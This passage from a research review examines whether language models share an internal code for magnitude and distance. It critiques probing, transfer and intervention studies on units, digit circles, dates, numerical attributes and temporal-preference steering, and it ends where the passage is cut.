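Knowing only which numeral and which unit is larger predicts the model's preference better than knowing the true margin. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the model combines crude cues. Their results were similar in most other settings, but for mixed metric and imperial lengths, these two comparisons alone predicted the preference less well than the margin did (0.703 against 0.777). A yard is nearly as long as a metre, so knowing which unit is larger helps little there.

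The comparison is a little unfair to the rival explanation. The regression treats preference as linear in the margin, but a model that always chose the right answer might switch abruptly between answers at zero. The researchers included the signs of the two differences as inputs, but not the sign of the margin.

The task also allows pairs with the same unit, such as 1.2 m and 1.5 m, for which the sign of the number difference gives the correct answer. For close metric lengths in different units, the number and unit differences always have opposite signs. The signs could therefore predict preference well if the model was right about same-unit pairs and had no clear preference on the others. Comparing accuracy on the two kinds of pair at the same margin could separate the explanations. Noise on a common scale should affect both equally, whereas crude cues should mainly reduce accuracy on pairs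 with different units.

#### What the interventions add

The researchers also intervened on the hidden states with Distributed Alignment Search, the method that Steele and colleagues used to swap subspaces between texts. They took the number difference from one comparison and the unit difference from another, and put both into a third. Half of the swaps should have changed the answer, so guessing would score 50 percent. On metric lengths, the smallest model's answer matched the prediction in 88 percent of cases at layer 8 and 94 percent at layer 16. Swapping the two quantities on a common scale also beat chance but worked less well.

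However, the predicted answer came from adding the two exact differences, which is the correct rule. The interventions are therefore evidence that the model compares numerals and units separately before combining them, but not that it combines them crudely. The subspaces were also large, totaling 1,024 directions, compared with eight in Steele and colleagues' main experiment.

### Seconds against minutes

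Sasaki and colleagues tested only lengths and masses, but one can apply the same rules to time. A minute is 60 seconds, so the unit difference between seconds and minutes is −1.78. The table compares four durations with 3 minutes.

| First duration | Number difference | Unit difference | Margin | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | −0.18 | −1.78 | −1.95 | 3 minutes |
| 120 seconds | 1.60 | −1.78 | −0.18 | 3 minutes |
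| 240 seconds | 1.90 | −1.78 | 0.12 | 240 seconds |
| 7,200 seconds | 3.38 | −1.78 | 1.60 | 7,200 seconds |

It is easy to tell that 2 seconds is shorter than 3 minutes, because both the number and the unit are smaller. With 120 seconds, the number is larger but the unit is still smaller. The same is true of 240 seconds, so a rule that considers only which number and which unit is larger must give the same answer in both cases. One of those answers must be wrong, because 120 seconds is shorter than 3 minutes and 240 seconds is longer.

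Thresholds help with 7,200 seconds, because 7,200 is more than 1,000 times 3. Thresholds at whole powers of ten, like those for single numerals in the study, don't help with the two middle cases. Any numeral from 31 to 300 is more than 10 and at most 100 times as large as 3, so the rule gives the same answer for 31 seconds as for 300 seconds. If it picks the larger unit, it will be wrong from 181 to 300 seconds, and if it picks the larger numeral, it will be wrong from 31 to 179. A model with a noisy common scale would instead make most of its errors close to 180 seconds, on both sides.

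This could also explain why the models in Cacioli's study did no better than chance at comparing durations in mixed units, especially since their hidden states reflected the unit more than the amount.

### One circle for each digit

The rules so far treat each numeral as a single value, but a model may represent a numeral as separate digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with Llama 3 8B's addition errors. When the right answer is 833, a wrong answer is more likely to be 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100.

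Comparisons gave similar results. Llama had to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. It was right 94 percent of the time when the units digit differed, 97 percent for the tens and 92 percent for the hundreds. If it compared positions on a number line, the hundreds should have been easiest, because those numbers are furthest apart.

They trained a probe for each digit position to look for the digits in the hidden states. Each probe maps the hidden state to a point on a circle with period 10, like one of the circles that Feucht and colleagues found, except that the position depends only on that digit. They used numbers up to 2,000 and held out 200. Averaged over layers from the third onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91 percent of held-out numbers in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole range on one circle was right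 less than 1 percent of the time. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, while Mistral splits numbers into digits, so tokenisation can't fully explain the result. The Llama probes also identified up to 69 percent of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" written as words, although they were trained only on numerals.

The model seems to use these circles at least in part. Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle while Llama completed sums such as 375 + 0, where flipping the tens digit should give 325. The model produced the exact number intended in 10 to 15 percent of cases, compared with under 1 percent for an intervention along a linear direction, and about half of the answers were close. Levy and Geva had to scale up the digit's component by a factor of 19 to get this effect.

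#### Circles and the number line

On their own, these circles make a poor number line, like the ones for addition: 900 is as close to 0 as 100 is. A linear probe could still seem to find a number line, though. Levy and Geva don't work out how well it would do, but the calculation is short. For digits from 0 to 9, the best linear prediction of a digit *h* from its position on the circle is

$$\hat{h} = 4.5 - 3.24\,\sin\left(\frac{2\pi(h + 0.5)}{10}\right)$$

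This accounts for 63 percent of the variance in *h*. The same share applies to each digit, so a linear probe for the numbers 0 to 999 could reach an R-squared of 0.63 from the circles alone. However, it would predict 5.5 for both the digits 5 and 9, so numbers in the 900s would get the same predictions as the corresponding numbers in the 500s. An R-squared of 0.63 in this range is therefore weak evidence of a number line, and researchers should check whether the errors follow this pattern.

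Cacioli treats his logarithmic scale as evidence against the digit code, because logarithms predicted the distances between hidden states much better than digit count did. But Levy and Geva's code represents which digits a number has, not how many. Of Cacioli's numbers above 10, all but 15 end in zero, so his test could hardly reveal a circular code for the units digit. He also planned to look for periodic patterns only if the smooth curves fitted badly, which they never did. A model could well have both a logarithmic scale and a digit code, and Levy and Geva accept that their code may not be the only one.

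They suggest that representing each digit separately protects exact answers from noise. A 1 percent error turns 120 into roughly 121 on a number line, but it is too small to change a digit represented on its own circle. This helps more with arithmetic than with judging rough amounts.

Other work supports the digit code in arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions and tests them by intervention. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), just before Gemma 2 2B answered three-digit additions, the digits formed a circle at layer 25 but not at layer 15. Štefánik and colleagues studied numbers that take several tokens in a small Llama model, and could read the preceding piece of a number from its last token with 99 percent accuracy.

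Whether such circles form depends on training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared models trained only on addition. A circular probe identified a number's last digit from its embedding with 84 percent accuracy in a model trained on nine-digit sums, but with 11 percent accuracy, about chance, in one trained on three-digit sums.

### Spelling in judgements of similarity

Digits also matter when nobody asks for an exact answer. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, had six models rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llamas. The researchers predicted the ratings from two distances. One was the Levenshtein distance between the numerals, a measure of spelling. The other was a logarithmic distance,

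$$d(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|}$$

which is simply one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. (They added a tiny constant to each number so that zero would have a logarithm.) In two further conditions, they wrapped each number in "int()" or "str()", the programming terms for treating something as an integer or as a string of characters.

| Prompt | R-squared, both distances | Logarithmic only | Spelling only | Added by spelling |
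|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| "int()" | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| "str()" | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The last column is the first score minus the second. Numerical distance predicts the ratings best, but spelling still helps when the prompt marks the items as integers. Spelling matters more in unfamiliar notation. For Llama-3.1-70B, the R-squared for logarithmic distance alone fell from 0.78 with ordinary numbers to 0.34 with numbers in base 4, while the score for spelling rose from 0.11 to 0.37.

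The researchers then trained two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's layer 25 hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They used 9,500 pairs to train each probe and applied it to all 250,000 pairs of numbers below 500.

| Probe trained to predict | Correlation with logarithmic distance | Correlation with spelling distance |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic distance | 0.917 | 0.393 |
| Spelling distance | 0.527 | 0.650 |

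Marjieh and colleagues interpret this as a mixture of the two kinds of distance inside the model. The overlap in the first row is partly unavoidable. Nearby numbers often share their leading digits, so even a perfect probe for numerical distance would correlate somewhat with spelling. The second row is better evidence of mixing, because the spelling probe tracked numerical distance almost as closely as the spelling distance it was trained on. However, both probes, like those in *The Other Mind*, may partly be detecting the rating that the model is about to give.

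Mixing spelling distance with numerical distance can lead to wrong decisions. In one test, models had to choose which of two compounds, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. The wrong answer, 685, differs from the target in only one digit, while 791 differs in two. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong answer in 37 percent of such questions, and in 47 percent when the numbers had five digits. The rates for GPT-4o were 0.02 and 0.41 percent. GPT-4o's similarity ratings still depended heavily on spelling, so a model can encode spelling distance without using it when a task calls for comparing amounts.

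### Tokenisation or an ordered time axis

If only surface form mattered, models should reason worse about dates that their tokenisers split awkwardly. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) compared this explanation with another, the quality of a model's internal time axis. Their benchmark has 15,000 questions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. It includes several date formats and dates in the Islamic and Chinese lunar calendars.

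The tokenisation score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a tokeniser splits a year or month name, loses a separator, uses extra tokens or otherwise departs from a sensible division into day, month and year. Gemma 3's tokeniser scores 0.50 on the German "10. Oktober 2034" and 0.78 on the Hausa "Oktoba 10, 2034", where it splits the month name as well as the numbers.

For the time axis, the researchers averaged the hidden states for each year from 1990 to 2024 over several contexts and fitted a linear probe to predict the year. They call the probe's R-squared "linearity" and also computed it for months and days. The table shows how fragmentation and linearity correlated with accuracy across models.

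| Language | Fragmentation and accuracy in date arithmetic | Linearity and accuracy over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | weak | 0.75 |
| German | weak | 0.44 |
| Arabic | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |

A regression on 285,000 answers, controlling for differences between questions and between models, showed the same split. In Arabic and Hausa, which the researchers class as low-resource, the coefficient for a one-standard-deviation rise in fragmentation was −0.126. In the other three languages it was only 0.009, while the coefficient for linearity was 0.087. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that fragmented dates make models perform worse when a language has little training text, and that an ordered time axis matters more when it has plenty.

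This is a reasonable reply to the idea that tokenisation explains most errors, but a weaker one to the view that models work with digits, because English-language models may reassemble a fragmented date and still handle its digits separately.

A high linearity score for the years 1990 to 2024 doesn't rule this out. Their tens digits run 9, 0, 1, 2, which are neighbours on Levy and Geva's circle and form a short, almost straight arc. A linear probe that could read only this circle would reach an R-squared of about 0.93 on these years. The years 1900 to 1999 would be a better test, since they cover the whole circle. The probe also needs testing on held-out years, since it has only 35 to fit.

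The evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and their division of languages by resources is rough. They measure resources by the amount of web text, which is 47 gigabytes for Chinese, 28 for Arabic and 0.3 for Hausa, so Arabic is much closer to Chinese than to Hausa. GPT-4o even scored higher in Arabic (71 percent) than in English (54 percent).

### Where surface rules fall short

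The view is strongest at explaining errors across units and formats. Sasaki and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be higher when a question used "centimeter" rather than "cm", a difference that shouldn't matter much if the model first converted both quantities to a common scale. The view also explains why wrong sums often differ from the right answer in one digit, and why a spelling difference can make two close numbers seem far apart.

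This view is much less able to explain how models compare quantities written without numerals or units. The spelling of "Oslo" doesn't give its latitude, and "friend" and "stranger" contain no digits. Gould and colleagues' probe for numerals also worked on the names of months. Even for written numbers, rules about digits don't readily explain how a single linear probe in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* could recover size from both decimals and scientific notation.

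Sasaki and colleagues' rules require a model to represent magnitude to some degree. To use the fact that 7,200 is over 1,000 times as large as 3, a model must represent roughly how large each numeral is. It must also represent roughly how much longer a minute is than a second. Their results are therefore evidence against a single scale for complete quantities such as "120 seconds", but the model could still have a common scale for numerals and perhaps another for units. They repeated their interventions for lengths and for masses but report no attempt to apply a subspace learned on one to the other. If the subspace for the unit difference between metres and kilometres also worked for grams and kilograms, the model would have a shared code for the sizes of units.

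The rules may also describe only answers given without reasoning first. Sasaki and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version of the model that reasons before answering. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and answered correctly.

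## Whether transfer survives controls for correlated facts and wording

A probe trained on the areas of cities will probably also rank them roughly by population. Cities that cover more land tend to have more people, so this would happen even if the model had no shared code for size. Wording can also produce transfer without a shared code, because a probe that detects certain words or a certain style will work in any domain whose texts share them. Once researchers remove both effects, transfer should remain if several domains share a code, but mostly disappear if each domain has its own axis or if models rely on surface form.

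### Partial correlation

The usual control for a correlated fact is partial correlation. Let *Ŷ* be the predictions of the transferred probe, *Y* the target attribute and *Z* the source attribute. Then

$$r(\hat Y, Y \mid Z) = \frac{r(\hat Y,Y) - r(\hat Y,Z)\,r(Y,Z)}{\sqrt{\big(1-r(\hat Y,Z)^2\big)\big(1-r(Y,Z)^2\big)}}$$

The product in the numerator is the score we would expect if the predictions correlated with the target only because both correlate with the source. The denominator rescales what remains after subtracting this product.

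Suppose a probe for area predicts population with a correlation of 0.6. Its predictions correlate with area at 0.7, and area correlates with population at 0.8. The product is 0.56, so

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.56}{\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.36}} \approx 0.09$$

and almost nothing remains of the transfer. If area and population had correlated at only 0.3, the result would have been 0.57, and nearly all of it would have survived.

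The control works only for confounds that someone has measured. For example, area and population both correlate with how often people write about a place, and controlling for area doesn't remove that confound. Researchers can control for several measured confounds at once by regressing the predictions and the target on all of them and correlating the residuals, but they need enough items whose target values differ from what the confounds would predict.

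### Probes for facts about people and places

Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) applied this control to language models in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They expected different numerical attributes to share a subspace. Their test set, drawn from the public database Wikidata, contained 402 people with known years of birth, death and starting work, and 777 places with known area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude. They trained a separate probe for each attribute on 1,000 other examples.

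The probes used partial least squares, which suits data with more dimensions than items. The method finds a few directions along which the hidden states vary most closely with the attribute, then predicts the attribute from positions along those directions. For each attribute, the researchers averaged the results from the five combinations of layer and number of directions that best predicted the attribute the probe was trained on. Choosing combinations by their score on the target attribute gave higher transfer scores, so the choice must not depend on that score.

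The table gives average rank correlations, ignoring their sign. In one condition the prompt was a question about the attribute, such as "What is the area of Texas?", and in the other it contained only the name.

| Model | Own attribute, question | Other attributes, question | Own attribute, name only | Other attributes, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.818 | 0.251 | 0.736 | 0.206 |
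| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.807 | 0.291 | 0.736 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.731 | 0.196 | 0.674 | 0.178 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.766 | 0.207 | 0.728 | 0.190 |

Results for other attributes vary widely around their averages, with standard deviations of about 0.2. This is unsurprising, since some attributes are much more closely related than others. In larger samples from Wikidata, year of birth correlates with the start of work at 0.98, area with population at 0.57, and elevation with longitude at 0.01. Ignoring the sign also means a probe that put every item in reverse order would count as a complete success.

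Comparing the two prompts is more informative. When the prompt contains only a name, the hidden state is the same for every attribute, so a transferred probe can only pick up facts associated with the name. Most of the transfer already appeared with this prompt. If the model represented whatever number the question asked for on one common axis, adding the question should have raised the transfer scores almost to the own-attribute scores, but it raised them by only 0.02 to 0.10. This is evidence against a code common to all eight attributes, at least at the tokens and layers tested, though a few attributes could still share one.

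Some transfer scores were higher than correlated facts alone would explain. Area and population correlate at 0.57, so if a probe for area correlates with true area at 0.8 and is related to population only through area, its correlation with population should be about 0.8 × 0.57, or 0.46. Takagi and colleagues found that some scores matched or exceeded the real-world correlation between the two attributes, and they conclude that models exaggerate such correlations.

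### Guessing one fact from another

Takagi and colleagues used partial correlation to measure fidelity and contamination for each pair of attributes. Fidelity is how well a probe predicts its own attribute after controlling for the other one, and contamination is how well it predicts the other attribute after controlling for its own. These are the approximate values for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Probe trained on | Other attribute | Fidelity | Contamination |
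|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | Start of work | above 0.3 | below 0.2 |
| Start of work | Year of birth | below 0.2 | above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | below 0.6 | above 0.4 |

The probe trained on the start of work mostly detects year of birth, which it predicted better than the probe trained on year of birth did. The other models showed similar asymmetries. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store widely known facts more firmly, and that less well-known facts get mixed up with them.

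Correlated facts can contaminate a probe even if the model has no shared scale. A model that doesn't know when an obscure painter started work can estimate the date from her year of birth, and a probe for that date will then read the estimate. The model could likewise guess a town's area from its population. Partial correlation can't remove this effect, because it controls for the town's true area, not the model's guess.

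The results for years are also fragile, because small errors in the labels could produce an asymmetry. Suppose two attributes correlate at 0.98, and a probe's predictions correlate with the first at 0.85. If the predictions also correlate with the second at 0.85, their partial correlation with the second, controlling for the first, is 0.16. If they correlate with the second at 0.87, the partial correlation is 0.35. The year someone started work is vaguer than the year they were born, so its labels are probably noisier, which would lower the fidelity of its probe and raise the contamination.

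### From people to places

Takagi and colleagues also appear to have tested transfer across domains, by applying probes between people's dates and places' sizes. In their discussion, they say only that correlations between the attributes of people and those of places vary between models, with occasional moderate values in the two Llamas.

A city has no year of birth, so transfer between people's birth years and city populations can't come from a correlation between two facts about the same item. It also means partial correlation isn't possible. But the transfer could still come from a more general confound, such as fame. Nearly everyone remembered from antiquity is famous, and so is nearly every city of ten million people, so a probe that partly detected fame would link early dates with large populations.

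It is also unclear what a shared code would predict, because a year of birth is a coordinate and there is no reason for a later year to count as "more". The paper reports no comparison with random directions either, so a moderate correlation of unspecified sign is very weak evidence.

The paper's introduction says the findings confirm shared numerical subspaces, but its limitations section says the experiments did not identify a single subspace for arbitrary numerical attributes. The second statement fits the results better. Attributes that are related in the world overlap in the model, sometimes more than they should, but there is no good evidence that unrelated attributes overlap.

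### Irrelevant numbers in the prompt

A shared code might also allow one number to interfere with another. Takagi and colleagues asked the four models for an attribute of an item, such as the area of Sapporo, after giving them up to eight examples of the same attribute for other items (131 for Anaheim and 135 for Gdynia, for instance). They then measured how well the average of the example answers predicted the model's answer, controlling for the true answer.

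The examples shifted the models' answers towards the average of the examples. This shift grew with the number of examples in every model and was larger in the smaller models. With eight examples, the probes' readings at the final question mark also shifted towards the average, most strongly in the middle layers of the Llamas. The readings followed the examples more closely than the model's eventual answer, and this difference was greater in larger models, which suggests that larger models correct for some of the shift.

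This is good evidence that a number in the context can move a representation of magnitude, but not that domains share a code, because the examples always gave the same attribute as the question. Example areas would shift answers about area even if every attribute had its own axis. The examples also indicate the unit and the usual range, which could influence the answer when the model is uncertain. A more informative test would put years or durations before a question about area and check whether larger numbers still raised the answer. It would also need examples in which the larger amount had the smaller numeral.

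### The same size in a different notation

If the surface-form view is right, transfer should fail even within a single domain when the notation changes. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports a test of this in a footnote. The probes for log size in Mistral-7B used identically worded prompts about which of two numbers was larger, one in ordinary notation and one in scientific notation.

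| Trained on | Tested on | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Both notations | Both notations | above 0.998 |
| Ordinary | Scientific | 0.56 |
| Scientific | Ordinary | 0.34 |

The high score in the first row comes from a jointly trained probe, which could succeed even if each notation had its own direction. The other two rows report a stricter test, and their scores are much lower.

The numbers had two to nine digits, with each length equally common. In such a set, the exponent alone accounts for about 99 percent of the variance in log size, and so does the number of digits before the decimal point. A probe trained on one notation could therefore succeed by detecting an exponent or a digit count, but neither cue appears in the same form in the other notation. The researchers offer a similar explanation, noting that a probe trained on only one kind of data is underdetermined, meaning that many directions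 fit that data equally well.

However, these low R-squared scores don't rule out a shared order, and the paper gives no rank correlations for the transfer. On this set of numbers, a probe that ordered every number correctly but made each one about 35 times too large would also score 0.56. If it made each one about 75 times too large, it would score 0.34.

The paper has no result for transfer from these artificial prompts to natural text. Its R-squared of 0.51 on scientific papers comes from a new probe, trained on 4,000 numerals from such papers and tested on others. That probe's median error was 19 percent, compared with 2.3 percent on the artificial prompts. The researchers suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different subspaces. If they are right, a single probe might not work even within one domain, and transfer between lengths and durations could fail because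 the numbers have different roles rather than because they measure different kinds of quantity.

### Transfer judged against a typical value

*How Much is Left?* tests probes for remaining output length across tasks, keeping the quantity and the unit the same. It uses a different standard, comparing each transferred probe with a constant guess, the median remaining length in the target dataset. The researchers computed this median from the test answers, so no other constant could do better. The table shows each probe's average error on Llama-3.1-8B divided by the error of the constant guess, so a value below 1 means the probe is better.

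| Trained on | Counting up | Counting down | School maths | Multiple choice | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Counting down | 1.56 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
| School maths | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Multiple choice | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Long reasoning | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Across three models, probes trained on natural-language tasks beat the constant guess on a counting task in 10 of 18 cases, but probes trained on counting did not beat it on a natural-language task in any of 22 cases.

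The probe for counting down shows how training on a narrow set can give misleading results. It was almost perfect on its own task but had the worst score in the table when the model counted up. When a model counts down from 300 to 0, the last number it wrote indicates how many are left, so a probe can do very well by reading that number. When the model counts up, the number rises as the remaining length falls. *How are linear representations learned?* describes the general case for probes that separate two classes. If the relevant directions in two contexts point opposite ways, a probe trained in one context will swap the classes in the other.

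The researchers similarly attribute the asymmetry to the greater variety of natural-language tasks, which forces the probe to find something more general. This suggests that tests between domains should train the probe on varied sentences, and that a failure to transfer from a narrow source domain is uninformative.

Comparing a probe's predictions with a constant guess, as R-squared does, penalises errors of scale even when the predictions are in the right order. But beating the constant guess shows only that the predictions carry some information about the target, which could still come from the wording.

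### Testing what the words alone can predict

To check for the effect of wording, a researcher can fit a regression to the text alone, without any hidden states. When predicting the total length of Llama's answers to school maths problems, the constant guess was off by 58.7 tokens on average and the probe by 42.3. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary was off by 50.5, so simple features of the text accounted for half of the probe's advantage. In a transfer test, the researcher would train this regression on one domain and test it on the other, just like the probe, and would count only the probe's lead over the regression as evidence about the model.

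In an extreme example from image models, Kutluozen and colleagues trained a linear probe on the raw pixels of their cartoon scenes, shrunk to 32 by 32, and recovered the scenes' underlying quantities with an R-squared of 0.995. High scores within one drawing style therefore required no network. Kutluozen and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained ones, and the same comparison is a useful check on wording in language models. An untrained language model receives the same tokens as a trained one but has learned nothing from text, so any transfer it shows must come from wording.

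A single word can also affect a probe's prediction. In *How Much is Left?*, the predicted remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when a small Qwen model wrote "Wait", and barely changed at comparable points elsewhere. This could mean that the model had detected a mistake and its internal estimate of the remaining length had increased. But "Wait" tends to come before long continuations in the probe's training data, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may simply have responded to the word itself.

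### Long-term plans and abstract language

Removing obvious words isn't enough if the texts also differ in style. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, looked for a direction from short-term to long-term in Qwen3-32B. They wrote 500 questions with a short-term and a long-term answer, such as what a team can deliver in 30 days and what position it wants in 10 years. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each answer and subtracted the short-term average from the long-term one:

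$$d = \mu_{\text{long}} - \mu_{\text{short}}$$

This direction correctly classified 96 percent of the answers to held-out questions. On 300 other questions, whose answers contained no explicit time words, it reached 77 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. (Both figures are for the best layer.) So the direction picks up more than words like "days" and "years", but what it picks up may not be time. In one of these questions, a system has failed. The short-term answer is to contain the spreading damage, and the long-term answer is to redesign the architecture to prevent a recurrence. Mráz and Shenk warn that long-term answers tend to be more abstract, systemic and preventive, and short-term ones more local and reactive. The two kinds of answer also differ in urgency.

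Subtracting averages keeps every difference between the two sets of texts. Suppose that time and abstraction have separate directions at right angles, and that the long-term answers are on average 1 unit further along the time direction and 2 units further along the abstraction direction. A text's score along *d* is then proportional to

$$\text{time} + 2 \times \text{abstraction}$$

Two texts that differ by 1 unit in time alone are 1 point apart, while two that differ by 2 units in abstraction alone are 4 points apart. *d* would mostly measure abstraction, even though the researcher would call it a direction for time.

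Mráz and Shenk then used the direction to change the model's choices. They asked the model whether the user should take some money now or a larger amount later, with delays from an hour to ten years. From the answers, they estimated how many times larger the later amount had to be before the model recommended waiting. This ratio was 2.67 without intervention. Pushing the hidden states strongly towards "long-term" at layer 40 lowered it to 1.12, and an equal push towards "short-term" raised it to 8.34. Across the seven layers they tried, the ratio was 4.6 to 14.5 times as high under the short-term push as under the long-term one. With random directions of the same length, it was only 0.4 to 1.7 times as high, so the effect was specific to their direction.

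This is an impressive transfer from plans to money, but it is unclear what transferred. A push away from urgency would also make a model more willing to wait, even if the direction carried no information about the length of the delay. Most of the change came at long delays, which is some evidence that the effect of the push depends on the delay and isn't just a bias towards the word "now". However, a general push towards "now" could produce a similar pattern if it had most effect where the model was undecided. Willingness to wait is also a preference rather than a distance. Mráz and Shenk conclude that the direction probably carries, in part, a preference about time, and may carry a broader contrast between short-term and long-term styles of answer.

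### Why the problem is worst for psychological distance

Lengths and durations come with numerals and units, so an experimenter can change "5 kilometres" to "50 kilometres" and keep the rest of the sentence the same. Abstraction and urgency then hardly vary. This isn't possible for social distance or improbability, because texts about partners and strangers, or about likely and far-fetched events, usually differ in content and style.

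Abstraction is a particularly difficult confound because construal level theory predicts that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, socially distant, or unlikely. If text follows this pattern, a probe that detects only abstraction will transfer among all four kinds of distance, which is the same result that a shared code for psychological distance predicts.

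Text could link distance with abstraction even if distance has little effect on how people think, so the weak results of Calderon and colleagues' replication don't remove this worry. Their participants chose between ready-made descriptions of actions, whereas writers choose what to describe and usually know fewer details about a distant event than about one happening in front of them.

Partial correlation can help control for abstraction if people rate the test items for it. Suppose a probe for distance in time is tested on descriptions of friends and strangers, and its predictions correlate with social distance at 0.5. If the predictions also correlate with abstraction at 0.8, and abstraction correlates with social distance at 0.6, then controlling for abstraction reduces the predictions' correlation with social distance to 0.04.

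It would be better to write texts in which distance and abstraction vary independently, as in this example for time.

| | Concrete | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Near | This afternoon she will screw the hinge onto the door. | This afternoon she will try to be a better neighbour. |
| Far | In ten years she will screw the hinge onto the door. | In ten years she will try to be a better neighbour. |

If the near and far sets each contain equal numbers of abstract and concrete sentences, subtracting the near average from the far average cancels the difference in abstraction. The sentences would also have to express time in many different ways, or the probe could learn the phrase "ten years" instead of temporal distance. The social texts need the same balance and should avoid words such as "close" and "distant". Urgency and liking would also have to vary independently of distance, so the number of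 combinations grows quickly.

Controlling for abstraction can also remove too much. If a model represents distant things as abstract because they are distant, abstraction is part of how it represents distance, and removing it will make a real shared code look weaker. A partial correlation near zero could therefore mean either that the probe only detected a style of writing or that the model uses one direction for both distance and abstraction. An experimenter could try to distinguish these by shifting hidden states along the abstraction direction while the model judges how long ago an event happened or how well two people know each other. If the direction only carries style, those judgements shouldn't change.

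## Whether the model uses what the probes read

Even when a probe passes every control for wording and correlated facts, the model may not use what the probe reads to produce its answers. Hidden states carry far more information than any one question needs. The statistics of text can also put months or places in order inside a model, whether or not later layers depend on that order. Finding out whether they do requires an intervention.

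### Pushing a hidden state along a probe direction

Suppose a linear probe with weights **w** reads a birth year of 1902 from the hidden state **h** on the last token of "Karl Popper". To make it read 1930, a researcher has to move the reading by Δ = 28 years. The smallest change that does this is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\Delta}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

because **w**·(**h**′ − **h**) is then exactly Δ. The researcher puts **h**′ in place of **h**, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and looks at the model's answer to a question about when Popper was born. If the model takes the year from this direction, the answer should move to about 1930. If the answer is still 1902, the model may not use the direction, or earlier layers may already have copied the year to other tokens.

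The usual controls, random directions of the same length and different values of Δ, apply here too. Asking the model unrelated questions is also useful, since a push along a birth-year direction shouldn't change its answer about Popper's nationality.

Random directions can be a weak control for steering experiments. Hidden states vary mostly within a small share of their dimensions, so a random vector added to them falls mostly outside those dimensions, where later layers are unlikely to respond much. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared vectors that make a model perform a task with other vectors of the same length. The Llama model responded selectively to the task direction, but the Qwen model also responded to several other structured directions.

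One push to the hidden states made Qwen turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and another made Llama translate English into Spanish. The pushes that worked were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between hidden states when the prompt demonstrated the task correctly and when it didn't. Scaled down to the length of that difference, the same pushes did very little. An intervention can therefore control an answer without recreating the state that the model normally uses.

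Another experiment in the paper gives much stronger evidence that the model uses the values it represents. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then altered the hidden state behind one written value, leaving the text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered value in 80 and 91 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent for random changes. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. The model was therefore calculating with the altered value. Most interventions on quantities test only the immediate answer.

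### Moving cities on the map

*More than Correlation* tested in 2023 whether maps like those in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* affect what a model does. It used DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, which have 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters and are very small by today's standards. The researchers fitted probes for latitude and longitude, then changed a city's hidden state in small steps that made the probes' readings either more or less accurate. After these changes, they asked GPT-Neo to name the city's country.

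Accuracy rose by only 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps towards the true location, but fell to nearly zero after 80 steps in the other direction. The researchers suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates couldn't help much.

The procedure itself may explain much of the difference. Suppose the probe is linear and each step towards the true location shrinks its error by 10 percent, so that 80 steps remove nearly all of the error. If each step away from the true location enlarges the error by 10 percent, 80 steps multiply it by 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000. A hidden state that far from its normal range could ruin the model's answers on any topic. The researchers left testing on tasks unrelated to geography for future work, so the collapse is weak evidence that the model uses coordinates specifically.

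In a more informative test, which used a targeted edit, the researchers trained a separate classifier to read a city's country from GPT-Neo's final hidden states, then moved Tokyo's representation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires in an earlier layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. The changes were too small to alter the classifier's answer, but general damage to the model wouldn't have shifted the scores towards the right continent.

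### Changing dates and populations step by step

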